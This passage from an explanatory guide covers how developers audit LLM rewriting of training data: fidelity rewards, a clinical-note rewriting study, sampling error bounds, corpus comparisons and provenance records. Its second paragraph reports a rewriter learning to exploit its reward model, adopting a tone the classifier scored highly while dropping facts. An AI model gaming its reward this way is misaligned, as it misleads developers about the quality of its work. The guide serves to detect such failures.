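The fidelity rewards improved commonsense reasoning much more than world knowledge. This suggests much of the benefit came from something other than preserved facts, perhaps from keeping the length and structure of real documents. The experiment removed all three fidelity rewards together, so it can't separate these effects.

A rewriter can also learn to exploit its reward. When Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with a classifier that developers use to select web pages, the rewriter adopted an academic tone that the classifier scored highly. This is the version that omitted every Gallipoli death figure. A rewriter could learn to exploit a fidelity score in the same way, so a developer should keep at least one check out of the rewriter's training.

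*Kimi K2* splits long documents into segments, rewrites them in order while preserving the context, and joins the results. It then compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source as an "initial quality control step". The paper doesn't report how it measures the match, what score a passage needs to pass, or what share of rewrites failed, so other developers can't tell whether the check would catch a missing date or only a change of subject.

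### Checks on 4.6 million clinical notes

Liu and colleagues applied most of these checks to the same rewritten corpus. They took 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rephrased every note, once as a whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

How much information the rewrites seemed to lose depended on the check. Classifiers trained on rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and billing groups about as well as classifiers trained on the originals. But assigning diagnosis codes, a task with nearly 8,000 possible codes, depends on small details. On this task, the F1 score was 0.564 with the original notes, 0.45 to 0.52 with notes rewritten whole, and 0.52 to 0.55 with notes rewritten in chunks.

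The choice of prompt changed the similarity scores a lot but hardly affected readmission prediction. A low score may therefore reflect a change in style that loses little information.

The team also measured entailment in both directions for 25 notes, using one Gemini model to split the text into claims and another to judge them. The table gives results for the five longest notes. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share without support, so it is approximate.

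| Rewriter and method | Precision | Recall | Claims per note | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 | 10 |
| Llama, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 | 39 |
| Mistral, whole note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 | 8 |
| Mistral, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 | 16 |

When Llama rewrote the notes in chunks, it preserved far more of their claims. Precision fell by less than four points, but the rewrites were so much longer that the number of unsupported claims in each note roughly quadrupled. Liu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to missing context, where the rewriter guesses at something that the note explains in another chunk. Keeping the context between segments, as the Kimi team does, might reduce these errors.

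One of the researchers, with a background in medical informatics, examined a sample and found that the most common type of error was misreading the clinical context. One rewrite described a patient as a non-smoker although the note mentioned tobacco use. Another reported a blood pressure reading of 142 as a breathing rate. The models also sometimes invented names and dates to fill blanks where private details had been removed, such as naming one patient "Mr. John Doe".

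Liu and colleagues also had the models rewrite their own output over five rounds. They trained new classifiers after each round but never retrained the rewriters. The classifiers' scores stayed stable on readmission prediction but fell steadily on diagnosis coding, sometimes by a large margin. They found no collapse, which they define as a score of zero.

The stable readmission result is weak reassurance because the score had little room to fall. With the original notes, the classifier scored only about 0.63, and random guessing scores 0.5. A developer who monitored only that task would have missed five rounds of decline.

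The rewriters were fairly small models from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The precision and recall figures are also rough because they are based on only five long notes.

### What a sample can prove

A strict check on every document in a large corpus can cost more than the rewriting. For some long clinical notes, a single comparison took more than 500 calls to Gemini. Developers therefore have to run their most careful checks on samples, and even if those checks find no errors, the full corpus may still contain many.

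Suppose that a fraction p of all rewrites is faulty, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance of finding no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer checks 3,000 documents and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, p, is about 0.1%. A corpus of 50 million documents could therefore contain up to about 50,000 faulty rewrites. The table gives the same limit for samples in which the reviewer finds errors.

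| Errors found in 3,000 documents | Upper limit on the error rate | Faulty rewrites in 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 79,000 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 129,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 283,000 |

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of planted errors, dividing each limit by 0.6 corrects for the misses. The limit for a sample in which the reviewer finds no errors then rises to about 83,000 faulty rewrites. Reviewers need to see the source beside the rewrite, because nothing in the Duluth conversation alone suggests that the trees were invented.

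The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Some reviewers would accept "a long time ago" in place of 1920 in a text for children, and others wouldn't. Recording the type of each error helps too, since 50,000 missing subheadings would matter much less than 50,000 reversed opinions.

### Separate samples for rare and sensitive topics

Most documents in a random sample are about common subjects. Suppose one document in 10,000 concerns lynching, or 5,000 documents in a corpus of 50 million. A sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 of them on average, and none about 74% of the time. The rewriter could remove the place and date from all 5,000, and the audit would probably find nothing wrong.

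A separate sample of documents on that subject solves this. If a reviewer checks 300 of the 5,000 documents and finds no errors, the upper limit on the subject's error rate is about 1%, or 50 documents. The developer has to find the documents by searching the source texts, because the rewriter may have removed the words that identify the subject.

Safety rewriting makes separate samples especially important, since it changes sensitive documents most. Useful groups include:

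- historical accounts of violence, and testimony from survivors;
- text in dialects that filters often flag by mistake;
- medical and legal documents, where a small change can reverse the advice;
- very long documents, where rewriters tend to omit more;
- documents with the highest harm scores.

Each extra group adds another chance of false reassurance. With 20 groups, each tested at the 95% level, the chance that at least one true error rate lies above its limit could be 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits together, the developer needs about twice as many documents from each group, or 600 instead of 300 for a limit of 1%. The resulting 12,000 comparisons are a lot of work for people but little compared with rewriting 50 million documents.

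### Comparing whole corpora

Even if every rewrite passes a comparison with its source, the corpus as a whole may have lost variety. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* uses "fidelity" to mean how closely generated data match the distribution of human data, which covers this kind of change. A developer should therefore check whether a dataset's authors measured fidelity for each rewrite or across the whole corpus.

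One corpus-level check compares the variance of features such as sentence length, reading level and informality across the flagged documents before and after rewriting. The straight-line fit described earlier then shows how much of the remaining variance comes from the source documents.

Another check is to list the rare words in the sources, those that occur between one and ten times, and calculate what share of them still occurs after rewriting. Spelling mistakes and website clutter should be removed from the list first, because losing them does no harm. The other missing words are worth reading individually, since they may include place names, slang or technical terms.

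Maini and colleagues search their corpus for phrases linked to 14 categories of harm and report how often these occur per million tokens. The harmful phrases became much less common after rewriting. The team notes that the count shouldn't reach zero, because a lesson about a harm has to mention it. A developer could check faithfulness by running the same search for towns, years and surnames. If harmful phrases fell by 80% and place names by 60%, the rewriter would also be removing many harmless details.

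A more general check trains a classifier to separate old text from new. It works in four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of source documents and rewrites.
2. Divide them into training and test sets, keeping each source and its rewrite in the same set.
3. Train a classifier to tell which documents are rewrites.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, where 50% is guessing.

If the classifier's accuracy is A, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 80% means a distance of at least 0.6. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

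High classifier accuracy may have a trivial cause. For example, the RePro prompt includes an instruction to begin with "Here is a paraphrased version:", and if the pipeline failed to remove this phrase, the classifier could identify rewrites by it alone. The developer should check which features the classifier relies on, remove any trivial ones and retrain it. Some difference is also desirable, because a safety rewriter is supposed to change abusive text. The most informative test uses documents that needed little or no rewriting, because a classifier that can recognise those rewrites has detected an unintended change.

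### Comparing trained models

Some effects appear only in the trained model, including traits that pass every fidelity filter. To look for them, a developer can train several small models from scratch with the same settings and the same clean text, changing only what happens to the flagged documents:

- The original corpus keeps them.
- The filtered corpus replaces them with more clean text.
- One rewritten corpus has versions by the chosen rewriter.
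- Another rewritten corpus has versions by a rewriter from a different model family, with the same prompt.

Comparisons with models trained on the original and filtered corpora show whether rewriting is better than doing nothing or deleting the documents. The second rewriter helps identify the cause of any problem. If both models trained on rewrites fail to learn the place and date of the Duluth lynchings, the prompt is probably the cause. If only one fails, its rewriter is the more likely cause. Comparing the two models might also reveal an unusual preference that comes from one rewriter, but not one that both rewriters share, which is a real possibility because many models learn from similar data.

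Published studies have done parts of this. Maini and colleagues compared raw, filtered and rewritten text, but used only one rewriter. Yu and Xiong compared several rewriting methods on equal amounts of text, but they aimed to improve quality rather than safety.

Models trained on different versions of the data are harder to compare fairly when the versions differ in length. In the clinical study, Llama turned about 1.4 billion words of notes into 1.2 billion when it rewrote them whole and 2.2 billion when it worked in chunks. Training every model on the same number of documents gives some far more text than others, but training them all on the same number of tokens gives some fewer documents, so a careful developer would try both.

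A developer also needs to test models on original text, including dialect, historical documents and abuse, because a chatbot's users don't write like the rewriter. For most of their comparisons, Liu and colleagues used rewritten notes for both training and testing, which measures how much information the rewrites contain but not how well a model handles original text.

Differences between single training runs may be due to chance. If scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer trains three models on each corpus, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/3), or about 0.8 points. A difference of 1 point would then be weak evidence that the corpora have different effects. Repeating runs takes less compute with small models, though they may not show everything that happens in large ones.

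### Records of the source and the rewriter

None of these comparisons is possible later unless the developer keeps the right records. For each rewritten document, these should include:

- the source text or a secure link to it, with its address and date of collection;
- the score and reason that led to rewriting;
- the rewriter's name, exact version and base model;
- the full prompt, including any system prompt or constitution;
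- the sampling settings and the way the pipeline divided the text;
- the number of times a model has already rewritten the document, and which models did so;
- the results of each check, with the version of any LLM judge;
- any refusal, failed attempt or human correction.

Some of these details are easy to lose. *Safety Pretraining* picks its lesson prompts at random, so a general description of the method doesn't identify the prompt used for a particular rewrite. Companies can also update a model without changing its name. Most rewriters choose words partly at random, so running the same prompt again will usually produce a different text, and the developer has to store the rewrite along with the details of how it was made.

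Sometimes the developer can't keep the source even in restricted storage, for example because it contains private data. In that case the developer should finish the fidelity checks before deleting anything and keep the results, with the private details removed. A hash of the source, which is a short code calculated from the text, can later confirm whether another copy is identical, but it can't be used to recover the deleted text.
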